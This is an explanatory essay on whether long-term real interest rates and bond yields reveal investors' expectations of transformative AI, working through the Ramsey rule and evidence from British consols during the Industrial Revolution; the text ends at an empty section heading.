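# Past growth accelerations and what real interest rates can reveal about an AI takeoff

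## The claim that bond markets would show a coming AI boom

Interest rates on long-term government bonds depend in part on what investors expect of the distant future. People who lend money for thirty years give up spending now for spending later, so they want a higher rate if they expect to be much richer by then or doubt they will be alive. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this old economic idea to artificial intelligence in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They argued that if investors believed AI would soon make the world enormously richer or wipe out humanity, long-term interest rates would already be high, even after allowing for inflation, but rates were low.

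If the reasoning is sound, bond markets would give early warning of an AI takeoff, a rapid transformation of the economy by very capable AI. The warning would come from people with money at stake, and anyone could check it daily. But no economy has ever taken off this way, so the reasoning rests on theory and on how interest rates moved during much smaller accelerations, such as Britain's industrialisation.

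### How to read a bond

A government bond is a loan that its holder can sell. Its payments are fixed, but its price changes from day to day, and so does the return to a new buyer. The bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price and holds it until the government repays the loan. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Bonds and the Yield Curve* gives the example of a ten-year, $100 bond that pays $2 a year. At a price of $100, it yields 2%. If investors become willing to accept 1%, they will bid the price up to $109.50. A buyer at that price still receives $2 a year but loses $9.50 when the bond is repaid at $100, which reduces the return to 1% a year. Because yields rise when prices fall, investors who sell bonds in order to spend more push yields up.

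Most bonds promise sums of money, and inflation reduces what that money buys. The San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between the real interest rate and the nominal interest rate?* (2003) gives the example of a $100 loan at 8%. If prices rise by 5% over the year, the $108 the lender gets back buys only about 3% more than the $100 did when it was lent. The 8% is the nominal interest rate and the 3% is the real interest rate. While a loan is running, its real rate is the nominal rate minus the inflation that people expect, and nobody can observe that expectation directly.

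Inflation-linked bonds largely avoid this difficulty. The US version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), dates from 1997. According to the US Treasury's website TreasuryDirect, the principal follows the consumer price index, and the Treasury pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. If a $100 bond pays 1% and prices rise by 3% over the year, the principal becomes $103 and the interest $1.03. The holder's purchasing power grows by 1%, as it would if inflation were 6%. The yield on such a bond is therefore a market measure of the real rate, and subtracting it from the yield on an ordinary bond gives a rough measure of expected inflation. In an example from the FRED Blog's *Measuring expected inflation with breakevens*, five-year TIPS yielded –1.65% and ordinary five-year bonds 1.35%, so the two investments would do equally well if inflation were 3%. The TIPS yield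 in this example also shows that real rates can be negative.

TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright, 2008) found that few investors traded TIPS in the early years, and that those who did wanted extra yield for holding something hard to sell. Part of the high real yield of 1999 therefore reflected how hard TIPS were to sell rather than expected growth.

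The yield curve plots government bond yields against maturity. The term spread, which is the yield on a long bond minus the yield on a shorter one, measures its slope. The spread is normally positive, but on April 1, 2022, it was –0.06 percentage points, with two-year US bonds yielding 2.44% and ten-year bonds 2.38%, according to Brookings' *The Hutchins Center explains the yield curve*. If investors came to expect an AI boom in fifteen or twenty years, long yields should rise while short ones stayed the same, and the spread would widen.

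A forward rate shows the timing of such a change more precisely. Suppose inflation-linked bonds yield 2% a year over fifteen years and 2.5% over thirty. Then $100 grows to about $135 in fifteen years and about $210 in thirty. To get from $135 to $210, it has to grow by 3% a year, which is the forward rate for years 15 to 30. This rate isolates the years in which a distant boom would fall, while the thirty-year yield averages them with the earlier years.

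Long-term bond yields reflect not only expected short-term rates but also a term premium, the extra return investors usually want for the risk that rates or inflation will rise while their money is locked up. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, gives an example in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 4*. At the start of 2014 a ten-year US bond yielded 3.2%, of which an estimated 1.6 points were term premium. Over the following year the yield fell sharply because the premium collapsed, even though the part that reflected expected short-term rates rose slightly. It would have been wrong to read the falling yield as growing pessimism about the economy. Economists can only estimate the premium from statistical models, so they can't be sure how much of a change in yields reflects a change in expectations.

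### The argument of 2023

The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the human condition at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic version of the essay, divides it into aligned AI, which causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. These definitions are deliberately extreme. AI that raised growth to 8%, or that caused a catastrophe most people survived, would meet neither. Leaving out survivable catastrophes matters because people who fear hard times they will live through have a reason to save more.

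The 30% figure comes from Davidson (2021), who called growth at that pace explosive in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* According to Davidson's short summary of the work, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years and be almost fourteen times its starting size after a decade. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a slightly stricter test, under which output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash does not count.

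Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that either outcome gives people less reason to save. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, or in economists' terms, it has lower marginal utility. Someone who earns $50,000 now and is sure of $500,000 next year gains very little by saving $5,000 and would do better to borrow. For extinction, Chow and colleagues imagine an even chance that humanity will be gone in a year and a real interest rate of zero. A person who borrows $10 will have to repay it only if the world survives, so the expected repayment is $5. Borrowing remains a bargain until the rate reaches 100%, when the borrower has a one-half chance of having to repay $20 and the expected repayment equals the $10 borrowed.

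When many people try to save less and borrow more, lenders become scarce and the real rate rises until lending and borrowing match again. The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, ties the real rate to people's impatience and the growth of their consumption. The rise should appear in bonds that mature after the expected event, so a takeoff that investors expected in 2045 would move thirty-year yields but barely affect two-year yields. Short-term rates are also a poor guide because, over a few years, rates tend to affect growth rather than the reverse, as when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy.

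The claim so far is about what investors would do if they held certain beliefs. Bond prices can tell us about AI only if investors are also well informed and prices reflect what they know. This assumption is usually called the efficient market hypothesis, and its defenders point out that anyone who spots a mispricing can profit from it. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in 1954 that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, and correctly identified lithium as the secret ingredient. But somebody already knew what the ingredient was, unlike the date of a technology that does not yet exist. One reader replied to the essay that bond traders probably had no estimate of that date at all, in which case prices could not reflect one.

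Halperin conceded part of this in *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He accepted that markets are worse at pricing things far in the future, because a trader who is right may have to wait years to be paid. He pointed out that betting markets give absurd candidates a real chance four years before an American presidential election, since hardly anyone wants to tie up money that long to correct the odds. A thirty-year bond seems to have the same problem, though a trader can profit sooner if other investors change their minds.

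The remaining premise was that long-term real interest rates were low. The thirty-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over the year. Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond in the autumn of 2021 at a yield of –2.4%. American real yields rose by about two percentage points during 2022, but Chow and colleagues attributed this to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

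They concluded that either investors were right, and transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the second case, anyone who knew better could bet on a rise in real rates, or borrow cheaply and spend the money immediately, for instance on AI safety research. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, whose value would fall by roughly 4% for each percentage point that yields rose. A three-point rise would cost them about $2 trillion, or about $1 trillion if only yields on maturities beyond ten years rose. They found it hard to believe that professional investors would overlook so much money, and leaned towards the view that AI was further off, but called their argument one model among several that a forecaster should consult.

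Investors have less to gain from betting on extinction than on growth. A bet against bonds pays only if other investors come to share the same expectation while there is still time to spend the winnings, and in a sudden catastrophe they never do. Borrowing to spend now doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds, but few households or charities can borrow at the rates that governments pay.

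Besides AI being distant or markets being mistaken, a third possibility is that the theory linking growth to interest rates is wrong or incomplete. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which AI raises growth to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Other economists, including Andrews and Farboodi (2025), have looked for evidence in asset prices.

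Chow and colleagues have two reasons for using real interest rates rather than the more visible share prices of AI companies. First, extinction would make shares worthless, so a rising fear of it would lower share prices while hopes of growth raised them, and an observer could not separate the two effects. Second, even growth alone has an uncertain effect on share prices, because it raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and the discounting can outweigh the gain. Real rates should rise whether investors expect growth or extinction, so an observer could not tell from a high real rate alone which one they expected.

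### What earlier accelerations can test

No one has observed real interest rates ahead of 30% growth. In Chow and colleagues' data on inflation-linked bonds, real rates never went above 5%. The data begin in 1985 for Britain and in the 1990s for the other countries, and none of these countries came near explosive growth in those years. The essay's list of further work included the Industrial Revolution, China and the "East Asian Tigers", the Asian economies that industrialised rapidly after the Second World War. These are growth accelerations, which are lasting rises in an economy's growth rate rather than recoveries after a recession.

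How strongly a past growth acceleration tests the claim depends on its size. In a 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin said that American growth of 5% would be astounding yet hard to detect in interest rates, whereas growth above 10% would certainly push them up a lot. If so, a modest acceleration that left real rates flat is only weak evidence against the claim about AI. A large one that left rates flat in a free market, even though investors plainly saw it coming, would be much stronger evidence against it. A modest acceleration that did raise rates would also be limited support for the claim, because a relationship that holds when growth rises by two percentage points may not hold when it rises by 27.

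Four questions make the historical cases comparable.

1. **How large was the acceleration?** Growth that rises from 1% to 2% a year transforms a country over a century, but on common assumptions it would lift the real rate by only about one percentage point, which other influences can easily hide.

2. **Did anyone expect it?** The theory concerns expected growth. Investors who did not foresee a boom had no reason to save less beforehand, so a boom that took everyone by surprise is no test of whether expectations move rates. It does bear on whether markets see such things coming.

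3. **What did real rates, share prices and term spreads do?** Before inflation-linked bonds existed, a historian has to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from a nominal yield, and the choice of estimate can decide the answer. In September 2023 American inflation over the past year was 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. A bond that yielded 4.5% would have had a real yield of 0.8% on the backward-looking figure and 1.8% on the forecast.

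4. **What else was moving them?** Lenders to a government at war may want a higher yield because they fear default. Capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders, can cut a country's interest rates off from those abroad. Under financial repression, government rules hold rates below the level a free market would set. A surplus of saving, when people want to save more than firms want to invest, pushes real rates down even in a fast-growing economy. And a small country with open borders can borrow at the world's interest rate, so that its own boom may barely register in the yields on its bonds.

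## What the Ramsey rule predicts before an explosive acceleration

The Ramsey rule quantifies the claim that people who expect to be much richer will save less. It predicts an enormous rise in interest rates if investors are certain of explosive growth, but a far smaller one if they think it is only possible, even if they assign it a startlingly high probability.

### From a saving decision to a formula

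Take a household that spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,000 next year. Suppose that its well-being depends on the logarithm of its spending, so the value of an extra dollar halves when spending doubles. Suppose also that it is slightly impatient and discounts next year's well-being by 1%. Saving one more dollar costs it 1/50,000 of a unit of well-being now. Next year it gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth 1/51,000 of a unit before the discount. It has no reason to save either more or less when the loss equals the gain:

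1/50,000 = (1 + r) / (1.01 × 51,000)

The solution is r = 3%. If the household expected to spend $65,000 next year, 30% more than now, it would borrow at any rate below about 31%.

The general version replaces these fractions with marginal utility, written u′, and the 1% with a rate of impatience ρ:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. Economists call this the Euler equation. They usually assume that marginal utility falls in proportion to C^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The equation then becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (C₁/C₀)^(1/σ), and taking logarithms of both sides gives the Ramsey rule:

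r = ρ + g/σ

The rule is exact if r, ρ and the growth rate g are all continuously compounded, and a good approximation when they are small. The first term, ρ, covers ordinary impatience and also the risk of death, so a 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate. The second term is the effect of growth. When σ is 1, the case of logarithmic utility, a doubling of consumption halves marginal utility. When σ is 0.5 it cuts marginal utility to a quarter, so people need a much higher return before they will save for a richer future. (The 2023 essay uses σ for the inverse of this quantity, so there it multiplies growth instead of dividing it.)

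A whole economy, unlike a single household, can't bring forward next year's output, so the interest rate adjusts instead. Chow and colleagues simplify by holding the path of consumption fixed. In practice, people who expected a boom could consume somewhat more right away by investing less, which would also raise interest rates over nearer horizons.

### How much depends on σ

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, Chow and colleagues calculate that 1% growth in consumption per person implies a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had in 2023, and that 30% growth implies a rate of 31%. But economists' estimates of σ usually range from 0.2 to 2, so the predicted rates vary too.

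| σ | Real rate at 1% growth | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 11% | 151% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 61% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2% | 16% |

Even the rate in the bottom row is several times higher than any in the data on inflation-linked bonds. The value of σ matters more for ordinary accelerations. An extra percentage point of growth raises the real rate by five points if σ is 0.2 but by only half a point if σ is 2, and a half-point rise might be too small to detect in historical records.

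The rule predicts changes in the real rate better than it predicts the level. In Chow and colleagues' model, growth of 1.8% with no prospect of transformative AI gives a real rate of 2.8%, more than a percentage point above the actual thirty-year rate in the United States when they wrote. One likely reason for the gap is that people save against personal risks, such as losing a job. In a standard model with such risks, the rate is lower at every level of growth, but an extra point of growth still raises it by 1/σ points. The slope is the same in a simple overlapping-generations model, in which the people alive now don't live to see the distant future. Even if the households in these models ignore the future altogether, rates can still move, provided that investors in financial markets foresee the change.

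A more basic condition is that growth lowers the value of an extra dollar. It might not if people care mainly about keeping up with others, if there are always new goods they want to buy, or if the gains go to a few people.

### When growth is uncertain

Now suppose next year's spending is uncertain, and will be either $45,000 or $57,000 with equal probability. The average is still $51,000, but the value of an extra dollar rises more in the bad outcome than it falls in the good one. On average, an extra dollar is worth as much as if the household were sure to spend about $50,300. The household therefore wants to save more, which is called precautionary saving, and the interest rate that leaves it content falls from 3% to 1.6%.

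If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with mean g and variance Var, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

When growth is steady, the last term has little effect. If σ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is two percentage points, the term lowers the real rate by 0.02 points. A standard deviation of 20 points would lower it by two points, or by eight if σ were 0.5. News that raised expected growth could therefore lower the real rate if it also made future growth uncertain enough. The prospect of a disaster that people expect to survive can lower rates for the same reason.

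The bell-curve formula works poorly for a boom that will either happen or not, because a bell curve makes bad surprises as likely as good ones. Chow and colleagues note that a change that raises consumption in some possible futures and lowers it in none must raise the real rate, however uncertain the change is. A change that raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in others can move the rate either way. For a boom with no downside, the rate therefore has to be calculated by considering each possible future separately.

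### A boom that may never come

Suppose utility is logarithmic, ρ is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year. Everyone knows that growth may jump to 30% in year 15 and stay there until at least year 30, and that otherwise it will remain at 2%. All rates are continuously compounded.

Without the jump, every yield is 1% + 2% = 3%. If the jump is certain, consumption grows at 2% for fifteen years and 30% for another fifteen, an average of 16%, so the thirty-year yield is 17%. The ten-year yield is still 3%, because the bond matures before the jump.

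We can find the yield when the boom is uncertain by first pricing a bond that pays $100 in thirty years and nothing before then. If people knew there would be no boom, they would pay $40.66 for it today, which is $100 discounted at 3% for thirty years. If they knew the boom would come, they would pay only 61 cents, because by year 30 they would be consuming about 120 times as much as now and another $100 would mean almost nothing to them.

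With a 20% chance of a boom, the bond is worth 80% of $40.66 plus 20% of $0.61, or $32.65. At that price, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years yields about 3.7%.

| Chance of the boom | Price of the bond | 30-year yield | Forward rate, years 15 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.65 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 20% | $32.65 | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| 50% | $20.63 | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 90% | $4.61 | 10.3% | 17.5% |
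| 100% | $0.61 | 17.0% | 31.0% |

People buy a bond for what its payment will be worth to them. At a 20% chance of a boom, more than 99% of the bond's price therefore comes from the futures in which there is no boom and they still need the money. Two shortcuts overstate the yield because they give the boom too much weight. Averaging the two yields gives 5.8% (one-fifth of 17% plus four-fifths of 3%), which is two points above the correct answer. Putting average consumption into the Ramsey rule gives an even larger error. People can expect on average to consume about 26 times as much in year 30 as today, which is growth of almost 11% a year and would imply a yield of nearly 12%.

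For the same reason, the size of the boom makes little difference. Once a bond is nearly worthless in the boom, making it worth even less barely changes its price today. If growth jumped to 10% instead of 30%, a 20% chance would still add half a percentage point to the thirty-year yield, compared with 0.73 points in the main example. If it jumped to 100%, the addition would be 0.74 points. The value of σ also matters little. A certain boom would add seven points to the thirty-year yield if σ were 2 and seventy if it were 0.2, but at a 20% chance the additions are only 0.64 and 0.74 points.

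### The most that a given probability can do

The example leads to a general limit. Let p be the probability that, by year T, AI has made the bond's payment nearly worthless to its holder, through either abundance or extinction. The lowest possible value of the bond in those futures is zero. Its price today must therefore be at least 1 − p times what it would be without AI. Converting prices into yields gives:

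rise in the T-year yield ≤ −ln(1 − p)/T

For a thirty-year bond, the limit is 0.35 percentage points at a probability of 10%, 0.74 points at 20%, 2.3 points at 50% and 7.7 points at 90%. The limit assumes that the prospect of AI doesn't change the other futures. If investors also expected a milder AI boom in those futures, yields could rise by more than the limit.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) derives the pricing equation behind this limit. In its model, financial assets stop affecting people's well-being after a date that nobody knows in advance. A bond's yield depends on the probability that this date comes before the bond matures, and on how much people will value the money if it doesn't. The bond's price is the same whether the date brings a catastrophe or unlimited consumption.

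The simulations in the 2023 essay show the same pattern. Chow and colleagues let transformative AI arrive in any year and assumed a 15% chance that it would be unaligned. In their simulations, a 10% probability of arrival by 2043 raised the thirty-year rate by 0.5 percentage points, a 20% probability by 1.1 points and a 45% probability by about three points. These increases can exceed the limits for the 2043 probabilities because the bonds mature in about 2052 and the chance of arrival keeps growing after 2043. In the last case, it reaches about 63% by 2052, for which the limit is 3.3 points. When Chow and colleagues varied the chance that AI would be unaligned from zero to 100%, the thirty-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a boom would already make the bond nearly worthless and unaligned AI could reduce its value only slightly more.

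The chance that the future turns out worse than expected does matter. Adding a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053 reduced the three-point rise to 2.1 points. Bonds are most valuable in a stagnant economy, so even a modest chance of stagnation has a large effect on their price.

Climate economists reached a related result when they asked how to value benefits centuries away. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, concluded that if people plan their consumption optimally, the long-run discount rate declines towards its lowest possible value. *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?* uses the Ramsey rule to derive discount rates for different horizons when the return on capital is uncertain. In the example above, the lowest possible rate is 3%, the rate if there is no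 boom. If the chance of a boom is 20%, the yield is 3.7% at thirty years, about 3.4% at fifty years and 3.2% at a hundred years. The yield on a very long bond is therefore a poor indicator of a boom that might come in fifteen years.

### Reading a date off the yield curve

The same limit also gives the smallest probability that could explain a given rise in yields. If the prospect of AI has raised the T-year yield by x, the probability must be at least 1 − e^(−xT). For a rise of one percentage point, that minimum is 10% for a ten-year bond, 26% for a thirty-year bond and 39% for a fifty-year bond.

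These estimates depend heavily on knowing what yields would have been without AI. For a thirty-year bond, an analyst who misjudges that level by one percentage point could overlook investors' belief in a 26% chance of transformative AI, or wrongly infer that belief. The gap between the model and the actual American rate at the end of 2022 was more than one point. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by comparing two runs of their model, but nobody can observe today's bond market without the prospect of AI.

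The date of a boom is even harder to infer, because a single yield depends on both the boom's probability and its timing. Comparing maturities helps if investors have a particular date in mind. With a 20% chance of a boom starting in year 15, the forward rate is 6.3% for years 15 to 20, 3.9% for years 20 to 25 and 3.2% for years 25 to 30. The forward rate rises just after the expected date and soon falls back, even though the boom would continue.

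Nobody has such a precise date in mind for AI. Suppose the same 20% chance is spread over the thirty years, with an equal risk of a jump each year if it has not happened already. The thirty-year yield is then almost unchanged, at 3.65% instead of 3.73%, while the ten-year yield rises from 3% to about 3.5%. The bump disappears, and the different timing is noticeable only in the half-point rise in the ten-year yield, which a change in monetary policy could just as easily cause.

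If the danger were extinction, a risk that was the same every year would raise yields at all maturities equally and leave the term spread unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi get a similar result for forward rates beyond the point at which AI begins to affect growth. A higher annual chance of an event that makes assets irrelevant raises all these rates equally, whereas uncertainty about long-run growth lowers the more distant ones by more, because an error in the growth rate compounds. In principle, the slope of forward rates can therefore be used to distinguish uncertainty from the other influences, but not higher expected growth from a higher risk of extinction, since both raise all these rates equally.

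Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. In their simulations, a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2027 raised the thirty-year rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50% probability by 2032 raised it by 6.5. But both simulations assume that the yearly probability stays the same after those dates, which makes arrival by 2052 about 98% likely in the first case and 88% likely in the second. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of transforming the economy by 2027 and no chance afterwards would expect the thirty-year rate to rise by at most 2.3 points.

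Shorter bonds provide better evidence against that belief. On the essay's assumptions about growth, even odds of a boom within five years would raise the ten-year rate by nearly six points, whatever happened later. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so investors did not believe this. The evidence against a lower probability is much weaker. The economist Scott Sumner quotes a 2026 interview in which Halperin said that markets were not seeing a rapid acceleration in the next five or ten years, and maybe not in the next twenty. Low yields can support that statement if it means that investors don't think a boom is likely, but they can't show that investors give it no chance, since a 10% probability over thirty years would raise yields by about a third of a point.

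### Why high rates can also go with slow growth

Over a year or two, high real rates slow growth because prices and wages take time to adjust. When a central bank raises its interest rate, the real rate therefore rises too, and people cut their spending. If prices and wages adjusted at once, inflation would rise by as much as the interest rate, and the real rate would not change.

This is consistent with the Ramsey rule. In the same economy, with log utility, ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, a real rate of 3% is consistent with steady growth. If the central bank sets the real rate at 5% for one year, the rule requires consumption to grow by 4% over that year. But the higher rate does not make the economy more productive, so consumption a year from now will be where it would have been anyway. It can grow by 4% only if it first drops by about 2%. That drop offsets the 2% growth since the previous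 year, so an observer sees a high interest rate alongside a stagnant economy.

The harm comes from a rate that is too high for the economy at the time. Economists judge this by comparing the actual rate with the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail if prices and wages adjusted freely. Nobody can observe the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating how AI might affect it. Short-term rates therefore depend partly on both officials' and investors' guesses about AI's economic effects.

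Over a decade or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and faster growth raises the real rate as the rule predicts. A study that uses short-term rates and yearly growth mixes the two effects, so it may find a positive relationship between growth and rates, a negative one or none. Chow and colleagues therefore test the theory on bonds of ten years and longer. In the example, the extra two points for one year would add 0.2 points to a ten-year yield and 0.07 to a thirty-year yield. This would narrow the term spread, whereas the prospect of a distant boom would widen it. Actual long yields can move far more when central banks tighten, as they did in 2022. Chow and colleagues think the risk premium on long bonds also rose that year.

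## Britain from 1760 to 1850

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its government had already been selling long-term bonds to the public for decades. Its bond market is therefore the earliest in which investors could have priced in a lasting rise in growth before it happened. The evidence is hard to interpret because the rise was small and slow, and because Britain was at war with France for most of the years in which investors might have seen it coming.

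### A slow acceleration

Economic historians once thought that British growth rose sharply around 1800. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. In 1992 Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley put it at only about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1830, and later work supports them. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, reports that output per head grew by 0.19% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.44% in the second half and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. Crafts (2019) notes that the newer estimates of growth for the three decades after 1800 are even a little lower than his and Harley's.

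Most of the acceleration came late. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fits a series of straight-line trends to output per head and finds growth of 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% afterwards. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by inspecting the data, so 1822 is approximate. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds that growth in output per worker fell from 0.43% a year in the thirty years before 1800 to 0.31% between 1800 and 1830, then rose to 0.92%. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but until 1830 steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. According to *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), steam took so long to raise growth because the industries that used it were a small part of the economy and employers first had to move their workers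 into factories.

Chow and colleagues compare explosive growth with the Industrial Revolution, arguing that each multiplies the growth rate by about ten. In Britain, growth rose that much only over a very long period. Crafts and Mills put trend growth at 0.03% a year before 1663. The rise to 1.03% was more than tenfold, but it took over 150 years and included a burst of fairly fast growth in the late seventeenth century that faded. Between the eighteenth century and the years after 1822, growth rose roughly fourfold from a very low level.

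The table applies the Ramsey rule to these figures, using output per head as a stand-in for consumption, and shows the predicted rise in the real interest rate in percentage points.

| Change in annual growth per head | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.19% (1700–1750s) to 0.44% (1750s–1800s) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| From 0.19% (1700–1750s) to 0.74% (1800s–1850s) | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
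| From 0.27% (before 1822) to 1.03% (after 1822) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Even these figures exaggerate what a bond buyer would have seen in advance. Suppose the real rate in 1800 was 3%, σ was 1, and investors knew exactly what was coming. They would have discounted payments at 3% a year until 1822 and at 3.76% after that. A bond paying £3 a year for ever would have been worth about £90 instead of £100, so it would have yielded 3.35%. Perfect foresight of the Industrial Revolution would have raised the yield by about a third of a percentage point, or by 0.6 points if σ were 0.5.

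### Consols in war and peace

Consols, short for consolidated annuities, were such bonds. They paid £3 a year on each £100 of face value, and the government had no deadline for repaying the principal. They yielded a little over 3% in 1792, the last year of peace, and almost 6% in 1798. In November 1813 the government raised £22 million by issuing £38.9 million of 3% debt, so lenders paid about £57 for each £100 of face value and earned 5.3%. By 1824 the yield was back below 3.5%, and in 1850 it was close to 3%. Yields were highest during the war and fell as growth accelerated.

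In *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out*, Clark measured how closely consol yields followed the wars between 1727 and 1840. When military spending rose by 10% of GDP, the yield tended to rise by about 1.2 percentage points, but when borrowing rose by the same amount, the yield tended to rise by only about 0.4 points. With no military spending and no borrowing, the predicted yield was 3.03%. Interest on the East India Company's six-month bonds also rose when the government borrowed heavily. Expectations of a distant boom would not have moved six-month rates, so this pattern suggests that the wars raised them.

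All of these are nominal yields, and nobody surveyed investors about the inflation they expected. Until 1797 anyone could exchange banknotes for gold, which limited how many notes banks could issue. The government then suspended this right until 1821. Robert Barro, in *Government Spending, Interest Rates, Prices, and Budget Deficits in the United Kingdom* (1987), found that wartime spending was associated with faster growth in the supply of banknotes only during this suspension and the one that accompanied the First World War. During the suspension, investors' inflation expectations therefore depended on when they thought the war would end and whether banknotes would become exchangeable for gold again.

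The two obvious assumptions about expected inflation give very different real yields for 1813. Clark's figures for farm rents imply that prices rose by about 1.6% a year between 1760 and 1814. An investor who expected that to continue would have expected a real return of 3.7% from the 5.3% yield of 1813. One who expected prices to fall by 1% a year after the war would have expected 6.3%. Prices did fall. Clark estimates that the money value of English and Welsh output was 8% lower in 1822 than in 1814, although the economy had grown. Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski subtracted actual inflation and concluded that real yields were lower during the wars with France. Jeffrey Williamson replied that people at the time rightly expected prices to fall, so the real rate they expected was high.

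Land offers a way to avoid this problem because farm rents tended to rise with prices. The ratio of a farm's rent to its purchase price therefore works somewhat like the yield on an inflation-linked bond. Clark collected such ratios from the records of English charities, whose property a government commission investigated between 1818 and 1840. His estimates average 3.6% for 1760–89, 3.4% for 1790–1814 and 3.2% for 1815–39. If anything, the real return on land seems to have fallen slightly as growth picked up.

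This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the margin of error on each five-year estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points, about as large as the rise that the Ramsey rule predicts. Second, buyers who expect rents to grow faster will pay more for a farm, which lowers the ratio of rent to price. If σ is 1 and buyers expect rents to grow as fast as consumption, this effect exactly cancels the rise in the interest rate, and the ratio does not change. Real farm rents grew by only about 0.45% a year between 1760 and 1814, so the cancellation was probably incomplete.

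### Did war debt crowd out investment?

Few governments have borrowed as heavily as Britain's did in this period. According to Clark's *Government Debt, War, and Crowding Out* (1999), war typically accounted for over 90% of government spending before 1799. Net government borrowing reached almost 15% of GDP in 1796, and the market value of government debt rose from 1.2 times GDP in 1793 to almost 2.2 times in 1824.

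Williamson argued in 1984 that this borrowing explains why growth was so slow. If savers have a fixed amount to lend, more government borrowing leaves less for houses, workshops and canals, an effect economists call crowding out. Williamson assumed that each pound of public borrowing displaced a pound of private investment, and calculated that without the wars with France real income would have grown 1.5 percentage points a year faster. If he was right, the borrowing should have raised real rates whether or not people were optimistic about the future.

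Joel Mokyr objected that there was little sign of such a rise. He and Larry Neal also argued that Williamson had overstated the debt by using its face value, and that foreigners held much of it. Clark accepts the criticism about face value but not the one about foreigners. By 1815 they held only about 2% of the long-term debt, down from 13–16% in the third quarter of the eighteenth century.

Clark bases his own case against crowding out on private returns. Most of Britain's capital was in buildings, and he estimates that interest rates would have had to rise by 0.5 to 1 percentage point to cut housing by 10%. But the returns on land and houses did not rise with either the deficit or the debt. House rents rose slightly less than building costs between 1780 and 1815, and brick production kept pace with GDP. Only the rates on private bonds and mortgages clearly rose in wartime, by 0.5 to 0.7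 percentage points.

If investment did not fall in 1796, consumption must have fallen by close to 15% of GDP, which raises the question of who did the saving. Clark tentatively suggests that the owners of wealth needed a new asset. Rents from land and houses fell from about 27% of GDP in the early eighteenth century to 18% by the 1830s, while interest on government debt rose from 3% to 7.5% by the 1820s. On this account, interest rates would have fallen if the government had not borrowed so much.

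Barro pointed out that the fall in consumption during a war also raises the real rate if people regard the war as temporary, because they expect to be better off when it ends and so want to borrow. A boom would raise rates in the same way. Suppose a war cuts consumption by 10% and people expect consumption to recover over five years. With σ at 1 and a normal rate of 3%, the yield on a consol rises to about 3.3%. An ordinary war could therefore have moved consol yields about as much as perfect foresight of the Industrial Revolution would have.

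### The risk that Britain would not pay

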